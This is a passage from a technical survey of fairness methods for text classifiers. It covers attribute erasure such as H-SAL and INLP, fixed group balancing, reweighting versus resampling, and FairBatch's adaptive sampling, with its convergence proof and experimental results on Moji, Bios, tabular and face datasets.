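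$$\lVert h - d(e(h), z)\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{HSIC}\big(e(h), z\big)$$

HSIC measures statistical dependence and, with suitable kernels, is zero only when two variables are independent. Since the decoder receives the attribute separately, the code can omit it without harming the reconstruction. The task classifier then uses the code, and classifying new texts requires neither the attribute label nor the decoder.

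Simai and colleagues prove that a code which allows perfect reconstruction and is fully independent of the attribute retains all the other information in the vector. The proof assumes that the attribute is independent of that other information, which is false for gender and occupation. When they gradually broke this assumption in a simulation, the attribute stayed hidden, and the code lost only the information entangled with the attribute.

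On BERT vectors of biographies, the code kept occupation accuracy at about 74% while reducing gender accuracy to about 56%. At the same gender accuracy, the strongest competing method, Obliviator, kept occupation accuracy at about 61%, even though it used occupation labels during erasure. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the evaluation keeps the best of five random seeds for every method. A run of 500 passes through the biographies took about nine minutes on an Nvidia H200 chip, compared with about 25 minutes for Obliviator without occupation labels.

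### Erasure without attribute labels

All the methods so far need an attribute label for each training text. In June 2026 Shao and colleagues replaced these labels with what people write about themselves. Their method, H-SAL, modifies SAL by replacing the group vector $\mathbf{z}_i$ with an encoder's vector for the writer's profile text. It removes the directions in which answers and profiles vary together.

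H-SAL was tested on answers from four Stack Exchange communities, where a classifier predicts whether readers found an answer helpful. The attributes were gender, country, display name, reputation and level of engagement, and H-SAL used none of these labels. In many settings it reduced the differences between groups, sometimes by more than erasure with the true labels, though it could lower accuracy. Some of that advantage may come from deleting more dimensions, since profile vectors supply many directions to remove and a binary attribute gives SAL only a few.

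The method works only if profiles reveal the attribute in the same way as the answers do. Shao and colleagues derive a lower bound on the correlation between answers and profiles. If the relevant directions line up and both answers and profiles have a correlation of 0.9 with the attribute, the bound is 0.62. If both correlations are 0.7, the bound doesn't guarantee a positive correlation. Moji and Bios have no separate profile texts, so H-SAL can't be run on them in this form.

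### INLP as a baseline for erasure

INLP is now mainly of historical interest as a way of removing linear information. LEACE and mean projection make the group means equal on the training data in one calculation, and they change the vectors less. INLP is also a weak baseline for nonlinear methods, because it was not designed to prevent a neural network from recovering the information.

INLP is harder to dismiss as a baseline for fairness, since deleting many directions sometimes narrows the TPR gap more than deleting a few. But its results vary between papers. On BERT vectors of biographies, with accuracy near 75% in each case, the gap after INLP was 9.5 points in Ravfogel and colleagues' paper, 6.5 in Haghighatkhah and colleagues' and 13.5 in Iskander and colleagues'. IGBP's gap of 9.9 points was smaller only than the 13.5-point result, although its accuracy was higher than in all three.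 Beating INLP is therefore weak evidence for a new method unless the paper tuned INLP's number of rounds and also compared the method with LEACE or mean projection.

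## How group-balanced sampling and FairBatch choose training batches

INLP and its successors change the vector that a classifier receives. Other methods instead change how often each group appears in training, or how much its examples count. The simplest version, fixed balancing, sets the groups' shares once, from a count of the data. FairBatch starts with the shares found in the data and keeps adjusting them during training to favour the group with the higher loss. fairlib's documentation, *Built-in Debiasing Methods*, describes it as "resampling dynamically during training".

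### What fixed balancing equalises

The texts of one class from one group form a cell. Moji has four cells, such as happy tweets in SAE, and Bios has 56. If $n_{y,g}$ of the $n$ training texts belong to class $y$ and group $g$, and $L_{y,g}$ is their average loss, the ordinary training loss is a weighted sum over cells:

$$L = \sum_{y,g} w_{y,g}\,L_{y,g}, \qquad w_{y,g} = \frac{n_{y,g}}{n}$$

Fixed balancing replaces these weights, and Han and colleagues compare three established forms of it. In the table, $n_y$ and $n_g$ are the sizes of a class and a group, and $|C|$ and $|G|$ are the numbers of classes and groups.

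| What is equal | Weight of a cell | Happy SAE tweets | Happy AAE tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary training) | $n_{y,g}/n$ | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Total size of each group | $n_{y,g}/(\lvert G\rvert\, n_g)$ | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Groups within each class | $n_y/(\lvert G\rvert\, n)$ | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| All cells | $1/(\lvert G\rvert\,\lvert C\rvert)$ | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Balancing the total size of each group changes nothing on Moji, where the two dialects already have equal totals, so the link between dialect and sentiment remains. It also does little on Bios, because women are 46% of the subjects overall.

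Balancing the groups within each class removes the link between dialect and sentiment. Each dialect then supplies half of the happy tweets and half of the sad ones, so a classifier that used only dialect would correctly label 50% of the weighted training data instead of 80%.

Making all cells equal has the same effect on Moji as balancing within classes, because Moji's two classes are the same size. Bios has 84 times as many professors as rappers. Balancing within classes keeps that ratio, but making all cells equal gives the two occupations the same total weight. The roughly 90 female rappers in the training data would then carry as much weight as all the male professors. Han and colleagues warn that making all cells equal depends heavily on the size of the smallest groups.

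### The equal-opportunity form

Han and colleagues add a fourth form, BTEO, which is balanced training with an equal-opportunity objective. For equal opportunity in its original sense, BTEO balances the groups only in the favourable class and leaves the other class as it is. With two groups, A and B, and $y = 1$ as the favourable class, the objective is

$$L^{\text{EO}} = \frac{n_1}{n}\cdot\frac{L_{1,A} + L_{1,B}}{2} \;+\; \frac{n_{0,A}}{n}\,L_{0,A} + \frac{n_{0,B}}{n}\,L_{0,B}$$

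If "happy" were the favourable label on Moji, the two happy cells would each get a weight of 0.25, and the sad cells would keep their weights of 0.10 and 0.40. When equal opportunity applies to every class, as on Moji and Bios, BTEO is the same as the existing method of balancing the groups within each class, and only the justification for the weights is new.

The cross-entropy loss for a text is $-\log \hat{p}$, where $\hat{p}$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. Han and colleagues treat a cell's average loss as an estimate of the negative log of its true positive rate (TPR), so cells with similar losses should have similar TPRs.

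The average loss is only loosely related to the TPR, because the TPR depends only on whether the correct label gets the highest probability. Suppose a classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.6 on each of four happy AAE tweets, and probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.18 on four happy SAE tweets. The average loss is 0.51 for both sets of tweets, but the TPR is 100% for AAE and 75% for SAE.

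Fixed balancing gives each cell equal weight regardless of how many texts it contains, but the losses can still differ. One group's texts may be harder to classify, perhaps because the encoder was trained on less text in that dialect.

### Resampling and reweighting

Reweighting and resampling are two ways to apply a set of weights. Reweighting keeps every text and multiplies its loss by a constant. To balance groups within each class, this constant is $n_y/(|G|\,n_{y,g})$, which is 2.5 for a happy SAE tweet and 0.625 for a happy AAE tweet. Resampling repeats texts from small cells or drops texts from large ones.

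Han and colleagues drop texts, which can be expensive. On Moji, balancing within classes leaves 10,000 tweets per cell, or 40,000 of the original 100,000. On Bios, the size of the training set depends strongly on the form:

| What is equal | Training biographies left |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 257,000 |
| Total size of each gender | 237,000 |
| Genders within each occupation | 37,000 |
| All cells | 5,000 |

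The last figure follows from the number of female rappers, about 90. Taking that many biographies from each of the 56 cells gives roughly 5,000. The set of 37,000 probably also keeps the occupations in their original proportions, so the most skewed occupation would limit the total. If 6% of dietitians are men, a set with equal numbers of male and female dietitians can use only 12% of all dietitian biographies. To keep the proportions, it must also use 12% of every other occupation, which gives about 31,000 biographies in total.

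In Han and colleagues' experiments on Bios, reweighting worked much better than dropping texts when the goal was to make all cells equal, as one would expect, since dropping left so few texts. When the goal was balance within each occupation, dropping texts gave higher accuracy and a smaller gap, even though reweighting used seven times as much data.

An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, offer an explanation for results of this second kind. Suppose two groups have shares $f_A$ and $f_B$ in the data and should have shares $a_A$ and $a_B$. Both methods give the same gradient on average, $\bar{g} = a_A g_A + a_B g_B$, where $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the groups' gradients for one parameter. But training estimates this average from small random batches, and the variance of the estimate differs. For a single draw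 it is

$$V_{\text{resample}} = a_A g_A^2 + a_B g_B^2 - \bar{g}^2, \qquad V_{\text{reweight}} = \frac{a_A^2}{f_A}\,g_A^2 + \frac{a_B^2}{f_B}\,g_B^2 - \bar{g}^2$$

Moji's happy tweets are 80% AAE and 20% SAE, and the target is 50% each. Suppose the gradient is 0 for AAE tweets, which the classifier already handles well, and 2 for SAE tweets. The average gradient is 1 with either resampling or reweighting. With resampling, half the draws give 0 and half give 2, so the variance is 1. With reweighting, 80% of draws still give 0 and the other 20% give $2.5 \times 2 = 5$, so the variance is 4.

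Reweighting can also be less noisy than resampling. If the gradients were 2 for AAE and 0 for SAE, its variance would be 0.25, compared with 1 for resampling. But a classifier that relies on dialect makes most of its mistakes in the rare cells, so the first case, where reweighting is noisier, is more typical of Moji.

Noisy gradients can drive training away from a good solution. An and colleagues show this with a one-parameter problem that has a good minimum at 1 and a worse one at −1. The group that determines the good minimum should make up 60% of the data but makes up only 10%. Their stability conditions limit the learning rate near the good minimum to 2 with resampling and $2 \times 0.1/0.6 \approx 0.33$ with reweighting. In a simulation with a learning rate of 0.5, a reweighted run that started at 1.1 ended at −1 after a few steps, while a resampled run stayed near 1.

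The resampling in this analysis draws texts at the target rates in every step and discards nothing permanently. FairBatch samples in the same way.

### FairBatch's two nested problems

Roh, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *FairBatch*, start from the effect that unequal sampling has on the training objective. If each draw picks text $i$ with probability $p_i$, the average gradient of a batch is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of

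$$L'(\theta) = \sum_i p_i\,\ell_i(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the classifier's parameters and $\ell_i$ is the loss on text $i$. Ordinary training software therefore minimises a reweighted loss without any change to the loss function, as long as something else chooses the batches. In PyTorch, a common software library for neural networks, using FairBatch means replacing one line of code, the one that sets the sampler.

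Fixed balancing derives the probabilities from the counts. FairBatch treats them as the unknowns of a second optimisation problem wrapped around the first. For equal opportunity with two groups, there is one unknown, $\lambda$. It is a sampling probability, unrelated to the $\lambda$ that weights the discriminator's loss in adversarial debiasing. Each draw has two steps:

1. Choose a subset of the data: class 1 of group A with probability $\lambda$, class 1 of group B with probability $n_1/n - \lambda$, or all of class 0 with probability $n_0/n$.
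2. Choose one text from that subset, with equal chances for each.

The share of class 1 in the batches stays at $n_1/n$ throughout, and $\lambda$ only divides it between the groups. The full problem is

$$\min_{\lambda \in [0,\,n_1/n]} \big|L_{1,A}(\theta_\lambda) - L_{1,B}(\theta_\lambda)\big|$$

$$\theta_\lambda = \arg\min_\theta \; \lambda\,L_{1,A}(\theta) + \Big(\frac{n_1}{n} - \lambda\Big)L_{1,B}(\theta) + \frac{n_0}{n}\,L_0(\theta)$$

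This is a bilevel problem. The inner problem, in the second line, is ordinary training with the current sampling probabilities. The outer problem is to find the $\lambda$ that gives the trained classifier the smallest gap in loss.

Roh and colleagues define $L$ with the 0/1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one. The average 0/1 loss in a cell is one minus its TPR, so the outer objective would be the TPR gap. But the 0/1 loss is flat almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't train on it. The outer step in the published pseudocode therefore compares averages of the training loss, normally cross-entropy. Two groups can have the same cross-entropy and different TPRs, as in the example of the eight happy tweets, so FairBatch may close the loss gap and leave some of the TPR gap.

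### The update

FairBatch doesn't solve the inner problem completely before it changes $\lambda$. After each pass through the data, or after a set number of batches, it computes the average losses of the current classifier on the training texts and moves $\lambda$ by a fixed step $\alpha$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(L_{1,A} - L_{1,B}\big)$$

If group A has the higher loss, its share grows by $\alpha$ and B's shrinks by the same amount. A sentence below the formula in the FairBatch paper gives the opposite direction, apparently by mistake, since the formula, the pseudocode and the proof all increase the share of the group with the higher loss.

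Each update moves $\lambda$ by $\alpha$, whether the losses differ by 0.6 or by 0.01, so once the losses are nearly equal, $\lambda$ keeps moving back and forth by $\alpha$. Roh and colleagues also tried updating $\lambda$ only when the gap between the losses exceeds a threshold, so that users could accept a larger gap in exchange for accuracy.

An older method, AdaFair, also gives more weight to examples that the current model treats badly. It is a form of boosting, which trains a series of models and combines them, and it changes the weights from one model to the next. FairBatch changes the weights within a single training run.

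### Two classes at once

On Moji the goal is equalized odds, for which FairBatch uses one sampling probability per class. Let $\lambda_H$ be the probability of drawing a happy SAE tweet and $\lambda_S$ that of drawing a sad AAE tweet. These are the two rare cells. The inner objective on Moji is then

$$\lambda_H L_{H,\text{SAE}} + (0.5 - \lambda_H)\,L_{H,\text{AAE}} + \lambda_S L_{S,\text{AAE}} + (0.5 - \lambda_S)\,L_{S,\text{SAE}}$$

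The outer objective is the larger of the two gaps:

$$\max\big\{\,|L_{H,\text{SAE}} - L_{H,\text{AAE}}|,\;\; |L_{S,\text{AAE}} - L_{S,\text{SAE}}|\,\big\}$$

Each update changes only the probability for the class with the wider gap in average loss between SAE and AAE tweets. Suppose the average loss on happy tweets is 0.9 for SAE and 0.3 for AAE, and the average loss on sad tweets is 0.4 for SAE and 0.8 for AAE. The gap is 0.6 for happy tweets and 0.4 for sad tweets, so FairBatch raises $\lambda_H$ by $\alpha$ and leaves $\lambda_S$ unchanged.

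This rule is a shortcut. Each probability affects every gap to some extent, because all the cells share one classifier. Let $d_i$ be the difference between the gradients of the two losses in gap $i$, and let $i^*$ be the widest gap. Changing $\lambda_i$ changes the widest gap at a rate whose size is

$$\big|\,d_{i^*}^{\top} H^{-1} d_i\,\big|$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the inner objective. For a network with hundreds of thousands of parameters, this matrix is far too large to compute and invert after every pass. Roh and colleagues therefore keep only the term for $i = i^*$. They reason that this term is the largest if the gradient differences are of similar size, because a vector lines up perfectly with itself.

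On Moji, the neglected effects probably help. A classifier trained on the original data tends to label SAE tweets sad. Drawing more happy SAE tweets weakens this tendency, which raises the loss on sad SAE tweets. That loss had been lower than the loss on sad AAE tweets, so the gap for sad tweets also narrows.

FairBatch can also aim for demographic parity by shifting sampling probability between the classes within each group. If all cells are the same size, parity holds if each group's error rate is the same in both classes, because the classifier then gives the positive label to exactly half of each group. Roh and colleagues derive a more general condition for cells of unequal size.

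### An example with batches of 1,024 tweets

Han and colleagues train their standard Moji classifier with batches of 1,024 tweets. At the start, $\lambda_H$ is 0.10, the share of happy SAE tweets in the data, so a batch contains about 102 of them and 410 happy AAE tweets. Suppose $\alpha = 0.005$, so that each update replaces about five happy AAE tweets in a batch with happy SAE ones. If happy SAE tweets keep having the higher loss, the batches change as follows:

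| Updates for happy tweets | $\lambda_H$ | Happy SAE tweets per batch | Happy AAE tweets per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 102 | 410 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 154 | 358 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 205 | 307 |
| 30 | 0.25 | 256 | 256 |
| 40 | 0.30 | 307 | 205 |

After thirty updates, the batches match those of fixed balancing within classes. If a full pass (an epoch) draws 100,000 tweets, 25,000 are now happy SAE tweets. The data contain only 10,000 of these, so each appears 2.5 times on average, which is also its weight in the reweighted version of fixed balancing. Each of the 40,000 happy AAE tweets appears 0.625 times on average, but which ones appear varies from pass to pass, so the classifier can learn from all of them, unlike when texts are dropped in advance.

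Fixed balancing uses a value of 0.25, which makes the counts equal, whereas FairBatch adjusts the value until the losses are equal, which may happen at 0.18 or not until 0.35. An experiment by Han and colleagues suggests that, on Moji, the best value lies beyond the point of equal counts. They reversed the original skew by reweighting the data so that AAE tweets made up 40% of the happy class and 60% of the sad class ($\lambda_H = 0.30$ in the table). Compared with equal groups, this reduced the TPR gap from 21.5 to 11.3 points and raised accuracy from 74.0% to 74.5%. Dropping texts instead of reweighting them reduced the gap by a similar amount, from 23.2 to 11.8 points. Han and colleagues found this value by trying several skews between 0.8 and 0.2. FairBatch adjusts the value during training, but it does so based on losses on the training data rather than the TPR gap on new texts.

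The step size $\alpha$ determines whether the search has time to finish. Roh and colleagues chose it by cross-validation from values between 0.0001 and 0.05, looking for the highest accuracy with a low fairness violation. Moving $\lambda$ from 0.10 to 0.25 takes 1,500 updates with the smallest of these values and three with the largest. With $\alpha = 0.005$ and one update per epoch, it takes thirty epochs if every update goes to the happy class, and up to sixty if the sad class needs the same correction. *Optimising Equal Opportunity Fairness in Model Training* trained on Moji for at most 60 epochs and stopped sooner if the classifier did not improve for five, so a small $\alpha$ could leave $\lambda$ well short of its best value when training ended.

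### What the convergence proof covers

For a single gap, Roh and colleagues prove that the updates bring $\lambda$ close to its best value $\lambda^*$. After $t$ updates,

$$|\lambda_t - \lambda^*| \;\le\; \max\big\{\,|\lambda_0 - \lambda^*| - t\alpha,\;\; \alpha\,\big\}$$

The distance shrinks by $\alpha$ with each update until it is no larger than $\alpha$.

The proof depends on the difference $L_{1,A} - L_{1,B}$ never growing as $\lambda$ increases. To see why it cannot grow, take two values $\lambda > \lambda'$ and their best parameters $\theta$ and $\theta'$. For $\lambda$, the parameters $\theta$ do at least as well as $\theta'$, and for $\lambda'$ the reverse is true. Adding these two inequalities and cancelling the common terms leaves

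$$(\lambda - \lambda')\big[L_{1,A}(\theta) - L_{1,B}(\theta)\big] \;\le\; (\lambda - \lambda')\big[L_{1,A}(\theta') - L_{1,B}(\theta')\big]$$

Since $\lambda - \lambda'$ is positive, the difference at $\theta$ is no larger than at $\theta'$. As $\lambda$ increases, the size of the gap can therefore only fall until the difference reaches zero and rise afterwards, which makes it a quasiconvex function of $\lambda$. The sign of the difference shows which side of the minimum $\lambda$ is on, so steps of fixed size are enough to find the minimum.

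Roh and colleagues state that the result holds if either the inner objective contains only the two losses in the gap, or all the losses are twice differentiable and the inner objective curves upwards in every direction at $\theta_\lambda$ for every possible $\lambda$. Convex losses, such as the logistic regression loss on fixed vectors, normally meet the second condition.

The inequality above also holds when the objective contains other terms, because they cancel, but it requires training to find the global minimum for each $\lambda$. Deep networks have non-convex losses, so gradient descent may not reach that minimum. Roh and colleagues acknowledge that they have no guarantee for this case and rely on experiments.

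Even for convex losses, FairBatch departs from the theorem in practice because it updates $\lambda$ while the classifier is still learning, whereas the proof compares fully trained classifiers. The bound also applies to $\lambda$, not to the gap. If group B's texts are much harder to classify, its loss may stay higher even when the batches contain no group A texts from that class. The best $\lambda$ is then at the end of its range, and a gap remains.

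The theorem's guarantee also covers only one gap, while Moji has two and Bios has 28, one for each occupation. In *Optimising Equal Opportunity Fairness in Model Training*, the classifier on top of the frozen encoder has two fully connected layers, which normally makes its loss non-convex. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to experiments of this kind on either dataset.

### Many classes and groups

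With more than two classes, FairBatch finds the class with the largest disparity after each epoch and adjusts only the probabilities for that class. A 60-epoch run on Bios therefore gives each occupation about two updates on average. Small occupations may receive more updates than average, because their average losses are computed from few texts and can differ widely by chance.

The step size also matters more on Bios. Rappers make up about 0.35% of the biographies, so the probability of drawing a female rapper must lie between 0 and 0.0035. A step of 0.005 is larger than this range but small for professors, who make up 30%. Measuring $\lambda$ as a share of each occupation, rather than of the whole batch, avoids this problem. Even so, a batch of 512 biographies contains fewer than two rappers on average.

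With more than two groups, the number of pairs grows quickly. Four groups form six pairs, and FairBatch would need a gap for each. To save computation, Roh and colleagues compare only neighbouring groups in a fixed order, which gives three gaps. If each neighbouring pair differs by at most 0.02 in loss, these differences can add up to 0.06 between the first and last groups.

### Adding the loss gap to the objective

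*Optimising Equal Opportunity Fairness in Model Training* also introduces a more direct way to reduce the loss gap, which is to add it to the training loss:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \kappa \sum_{y}\sum_{g} \big|L_{y,g} - L_y\big|$$

Here $L_y$ is the average loss in class $y$, and $\kappa$ sets the weight of the gap. The method does not change the sampling. In fairlib, Shen and colleagues classify it and FairBatch as methods that act during training, and fixed balancing as pre-processing.

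With two groups, the inner sum equals the difference between the groups' losses, for the same reason that the TPR distances added up to the difference between two TPRs. The objective then amounts to changing the weights of the cells:

$$w_{y,g} = \frac{n_{y,g}}{n} + \kappa \;\;\text{(higher loss)}, \qquad w_{y,g} = \frac{n_{y,g}}{n} - \kappa \;\;\text{(lower loss)}$$

On Moji, $\kappa = 0.15$ gives happy SAE and happy AAE tweets weights of 0.25 each from the first batch. FairBatch takes thirty updates with $\alpha = 0.005$ to reach the same balance. If happy SAE tweets have the lower loss in the next batch, their weight immediately drops to $0.10 - 0.15 = -0.05$, and that of happy AAE tweets rises to 0.55. With a negative weight, the training step moves toward a higher loss on those tweets.

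FairBatch's weights are probabilities, so they can't become negative, and they change by only $\alpha$ at a time. They also have an upper limit, since happy SAE tweets can fill at most the happy half of the batch, which is five times their share of the data. *Optimising Equal Opportunity Fairness in Model Training* presents the loss-gap objective's lack of such limits as an advantage, because a developer can trade more accuracy for fairness by raising $\kappa$.

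The loss-gap objective measures the gap on the texts in the current batch, where a small cell may have few texts or none, while FairBatch averages over the whole training set. FairBatch also resamples instead of reweighting, and *Optimising Equal Opportunity Fairness in Model Training* cites An and colleagues' analysis to explain why FairBatch did better on Bios.

A variant of the objective compares each cell's loss with the overall loss $L$ instead of the class average $L_y$. This pushes losses towards equality across classes as well as groups, which helps when some classes are much smaller than others. On Bios, the variant raised macro F1, a score that weights every occupation equally, from 72.1 to 75.1, with almost the same TPR gap.

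The same paper tested whether the benefit comes from raising the weight of the group with the higher loss or from lowering that of the other group. On Moji, doing both gave the smallest TPR gap, at 10.8 points, compared with 13.8 for raising alone and 14.5 for lowering alone. On Bios, raising alone worked best for fairness:

| Change in weights on Bios | Accuracy (%) | Macro F1 | TPR gap (points) |
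|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 81.5 | 72.1 | 12.8 |
| Only raise the higher-loss group | 80.0 | 72.1 | 9.0 |
| Only lower the lower-loss group | 76.7 | 53.2 | 19.2 |

The paper suggests that lowering weights harms the smaller occupations, which have few examples. In a small occupation, even a modest $\kappa$ can exceed the cell's original weight and make the new weight negative. FairBatch also lowers one group's weight by as much as it raises the other's, but never below zero.

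## What FairBatch achieved in experiments and where it fell short

Roh and colleagues tested FairBatch on tabular personal data and photographs of faces, not on text. For the tabular data they used logistic regression, whose convex loss suits the convergence theorem better than the loss of a text classifier with hidden layers.

### Equal opportunity on tabular data

The first experiments used three datasets. COMPAS has 5,278 records of criminal defendants, and the classifier predicts who will reoffend. Adult has 43,131 records from the US census, and the classifier predicts who earns more than $50,000 a year. The third is a synthetic set of 3,000 points with two features. The protected attribute in the two real datasets was gender. Each method ran with ten random seeds.

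Roh and colleagues measure disparity as the largest distance between a group's rate and the overall rate, so their figures are smaller than a TPR gap. For the surgeons in *Bias in Bios*, the TPR gap is 16.5 points, but the disparity would be 14.1, the distance between the women's rate and the overall rate.

| Method | COMPAS: accuracy, disparity | Adult: accuracy, disparity | Synthetic: accuracy, disparity |
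|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 68.1%, 0.239 | 84.5%, 0.054 | 88.5%, 0.115 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 68.3%, 0.067 | 84.1%, 0.016 | 83.7%, 0.026 |
| FairBatch | 68.1%, 0.022 | 84.4%, 0.011 | 85.5%, 0.012 |

On COMPAS, FairBatch removed nine-tenths of the disparity without losing accuracy. It was not the fairest method on every dataset. On the synthetic data, a method that adds a fairness term to the training loss reached a disparity of 0.007. On Adult, Label Bias Correction, which retrains the classifier many times with new weights, also reached 0.011.

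The comparison with fixed weights is more informative, because FairBatch's main claim is that weights should adapt. On Adult, cutting the data to the same number of records for each gender left the disparity at 0.054, and a fixed reweighting scheme raised it to 0.134. On COMPAS, the same scheme left a disparity of 0.137, about six times FairBatch's.

The comparison with the adversarial baseline is less informative about text classifiers. Roh and colleagues used the method of Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, whose adversary sees the classifier's output, but dropped a term that restricts the direction of training because training was more stable without it. Because logistic regression has no encoder, the comparison doesn't test whether hiding an attribute in a learned representation works better or worse than resampling.

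FairBatch also trained fairly quickly. Each batch took 1.5 times as long as in ordinary training, but on COMPAS it needed only 100 passes through the data instead of 300 and finished in 3.0 seconds, compared with 6.1 for ordinary training. On Adult it needed more passes and took 46.8 seconds, twice as long as ordinary training. Adversarial debiasing took 31.8 seconds on Adult, and AdaFair, the boosting method, took 792 seconds.

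### Demographic parity and equalized odds

FairBatch lost more accuracy when enforcing demographic parity. On the synthetic data, it reduced the disparity from 0.257 to 0.040, but accuracy fell from 88.5% to 79.4%. Adversarial debiasing reduced the disparity only to 0.063, with an accuracy of 81.2%. Some loss is unavoidable because the groups in this dataset have different shares of positive labels. On Adult, FairBatch reduced the disparity from 0.125 to 0.010, and accuracy fell from 84.5% to 82.3%. On COMPAS, the disparity fell from 0.192 to 0.036 with no loss of accuracy.

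Equalized odds is the criterion closest to the one used on Moji, and here FairBatch had the smallest advantage:

| Method | COMPAS | Adult | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.239 | 0.056 | 0.115 |
| Label Bias Correction | 0.063 | 0.027 | 0.026 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 0.082 | 0.033 | 0.030 |
| AdaFair | 0.066 | 0.038 | 0.029 |
| FairBatch | 0.052 | 0.036 | 0.038 |

On the synthetic data, FairBatch tied with fixed reweighting for the largest disparity among the seven treated classifiers. AdaFair was both fairer and more accurate (86.8% against 85.6%), but it needed 22,400 passes through the data, compared with 400 for FairBatch. On Adult, adversarial debiasing matched FairBatch's accuracy of 84.3% with a slightly smaller disparity. FairBatch may lose its lead because the convergence theorem doesn't cover equalized odds, but the experiments don't isolate the cause.

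### Fine-tuning on faces

Roh and colleagues also fine-tuned two image networks, ResNet18 and GoogLeNet, on the 23,708 photographs of UTKFace. The protected attribute was race, and the task was to predict either gender or one of four age bands. They compared FairBatch only with a baseline that cut every group to the size of the smallest.

On age, cutting left the smaller disparity in equalized odds:

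| Network | Untreated | Cutting | FairBatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.311 | 0.139 | 0.220 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.294 | 0.168 | 0.202 |

Cutting achieved this with accuracies of only 46.6% and 49.5%, whereas FairBatch, according to Roh and colleagues, reduced the disparity without sacrificing accuracy. The loss of accuracy from cutting is clearer on gender. ResNet18's accuracy was 89.3% before treatment, 89.4% with FairBatch and 59.2% after cutting, and GoogLeNet's was 88.8%, 89.1% and 60.6%. A small disparity is not much of an achievement for a classifier that is little better than chance, because it has few correct predictions to distribute unequally.

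FairBatch left about 70% of the original disparity on age. Fine-tuning lasted ten passes for ResNet18 and eight for GoogLeNet. FairBatch updated one class per pass, so each age band got two or three updates on average, which may have been too few.

### Biased labels

FairBatch treats the recorded labels as correct. Suppose group B has 100 qualified and 100 unqualified applicants, and prejudiced assessors recorded 20 of the qualified ones as unqualified. Of the 120 people now recorded as unqualified, a perfect classifier would appear to be wrong about 20, or 17%, while making no apparent mistakes in group A. If FairBatch is set to equalized odds, it samples those 120 people more often, including the mislabelled ones, which trains the classifier to reject more of group B. This would not happen with equal opportunity in its original form, which compares only people recorded as qualified. Roh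 and colleagues suggest aiming for similar prediction rates across groups when one group's labels are biased.

In *Fair Bayesian Data Selection via Generalized Discrepancy Measures*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested FairBatch on three face-photo datasets after corrupting the labels in a way that depended on the group. The task was always to predict gender. The protected attribute was race in UTKFace and FairFace, and heavy make-up in LFW-A.

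| Dataset and bias level | Accuracy (%), plain → FairBatch | Equal-opportunity gap, plain → FairBatch |
|---|---|---|
| UTKFace, 0.2 | 84.8 → 80.3 | 0.088 → 0.123 |
| UTKFace, 0.4 | 77.0 → 72.1 | 0.291 → 0.294 |
| LFW-A, 0.2 | 88.4 → 88.9 | 0.041 → 0.051 |
| LFW-A, 0.4 | 82.1 → 78.0 | 0.192 → 0.182 |
| FairFace, 0.2 | 71.6 → 68.5 | 0.198 → 0.168 |
| FairFace, 0.4 | 65.6 → 62.9 | 0.402 → 0.357 |

FairBatch lost accuracy in five of the six cases and narrowed the fairness gap in three. On UTKFace at the lower bias level, it was less accurate than plain training and had a larger gap. The evidence for the larger gap is weak because it comes from three runs, and the standard deviation of FairBatch's gap was 0.069, twice the difference between the two methods' gaps. The loss of accuracy at the higher bias level is clearer. On FairFace, FairBatch narrowed the gap but lost about three points of accuracy.

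This comparison comes from a paper promoting a rival method that also learns from a small set of correctly labelled examples, which FairBatch does not have. Even with those examples, none of the rival method's three versions had a smaller equal-opportunity gap than plain training on UTKFace at the lower bias level. The amount of label bias mattered far more than the choice between plain training and FairBatch. On UTKFace, doubling the bias roughly tripled the gap for plain training.

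### When the link between label and group changes

The people a classifier meets in use may not resemble the training data. How much this matters depends on the criterion. Suppose FairBatch has achieved demographic parity on Moji's training data, where 80% of AAE tweets and 20% of SAE tweets are happy. The classifier might label these shares of each cell happy:

| | Happy tweets | Sad tweets | All training tweets | All tweets if half are happy |
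|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAE | 60% | 10% | 50% | 35% |
| SAE | 90% | 40% | 50% | 65% |

On tweets where dialect and sentiment are unrelated, the same classifier goes from perfect parity to a difference of 30 points. Its TPR gap stays at 30 points in both classes, because the gap compares tweets within a class and doesn't depend on how many there are. A classifier that FairBatch has trained for equal opportunity therefore keeps its TPR gap when only the cell sizes change, but the gap can change if the tweets within a cell do, for example when new slang appears in one dialect.

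### Whether balanced batches are fairer

*Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization An Efficient Bilevel Framework* (Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel, 2026) reports that balanced sampling does not necessarily make a model fairer than uniform sampling does. Over 102 datasets from the US census, with gender as the sensitive attribute, logistic regression had an average unfairness of 0.347 and an accuracy of 76.3% with balanced weights, compared with 0.343 and 76.4% with uniform weights.

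The "uniform" weights already count each group's average loss equally, while the "balanced" weights give the smaller group more weight. Men and women are about equally numerous in census data, so the two sets of weights should be nearly the same and produce similar results. The experiment also measured individual fairness, which concerns how a model treats similar people, rather than equal opportunity. It did not test balancing within classes, which is the form that matters on Moji.

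Tanji and colleagues plotted several unfairness measures against the groups' weights and found curves with more than one local minimum. A method that adjusts the weights in small steps, as FairBatch does, can stop at a minimum that isn't the lowest. Roh and colleagues proved that this can't happen for a single loss gap, but their proof doesn't cover other measures of fairness.

Their second point is that FairBatch can produce a model whose average loss on one group could be lowered without raising it on the other. Minimising a weighted sum of the groups' average losses normally prevents this, but FairBatch weights each combination of group and class separately. This is hardly a fault on Moji, where 80% of AAE tweets are happy. A classifier can lower its average loss on AAE tweets by relying on dialect, which FairBatch is supposed to prevent.

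### Fairness that does not carry over to new data

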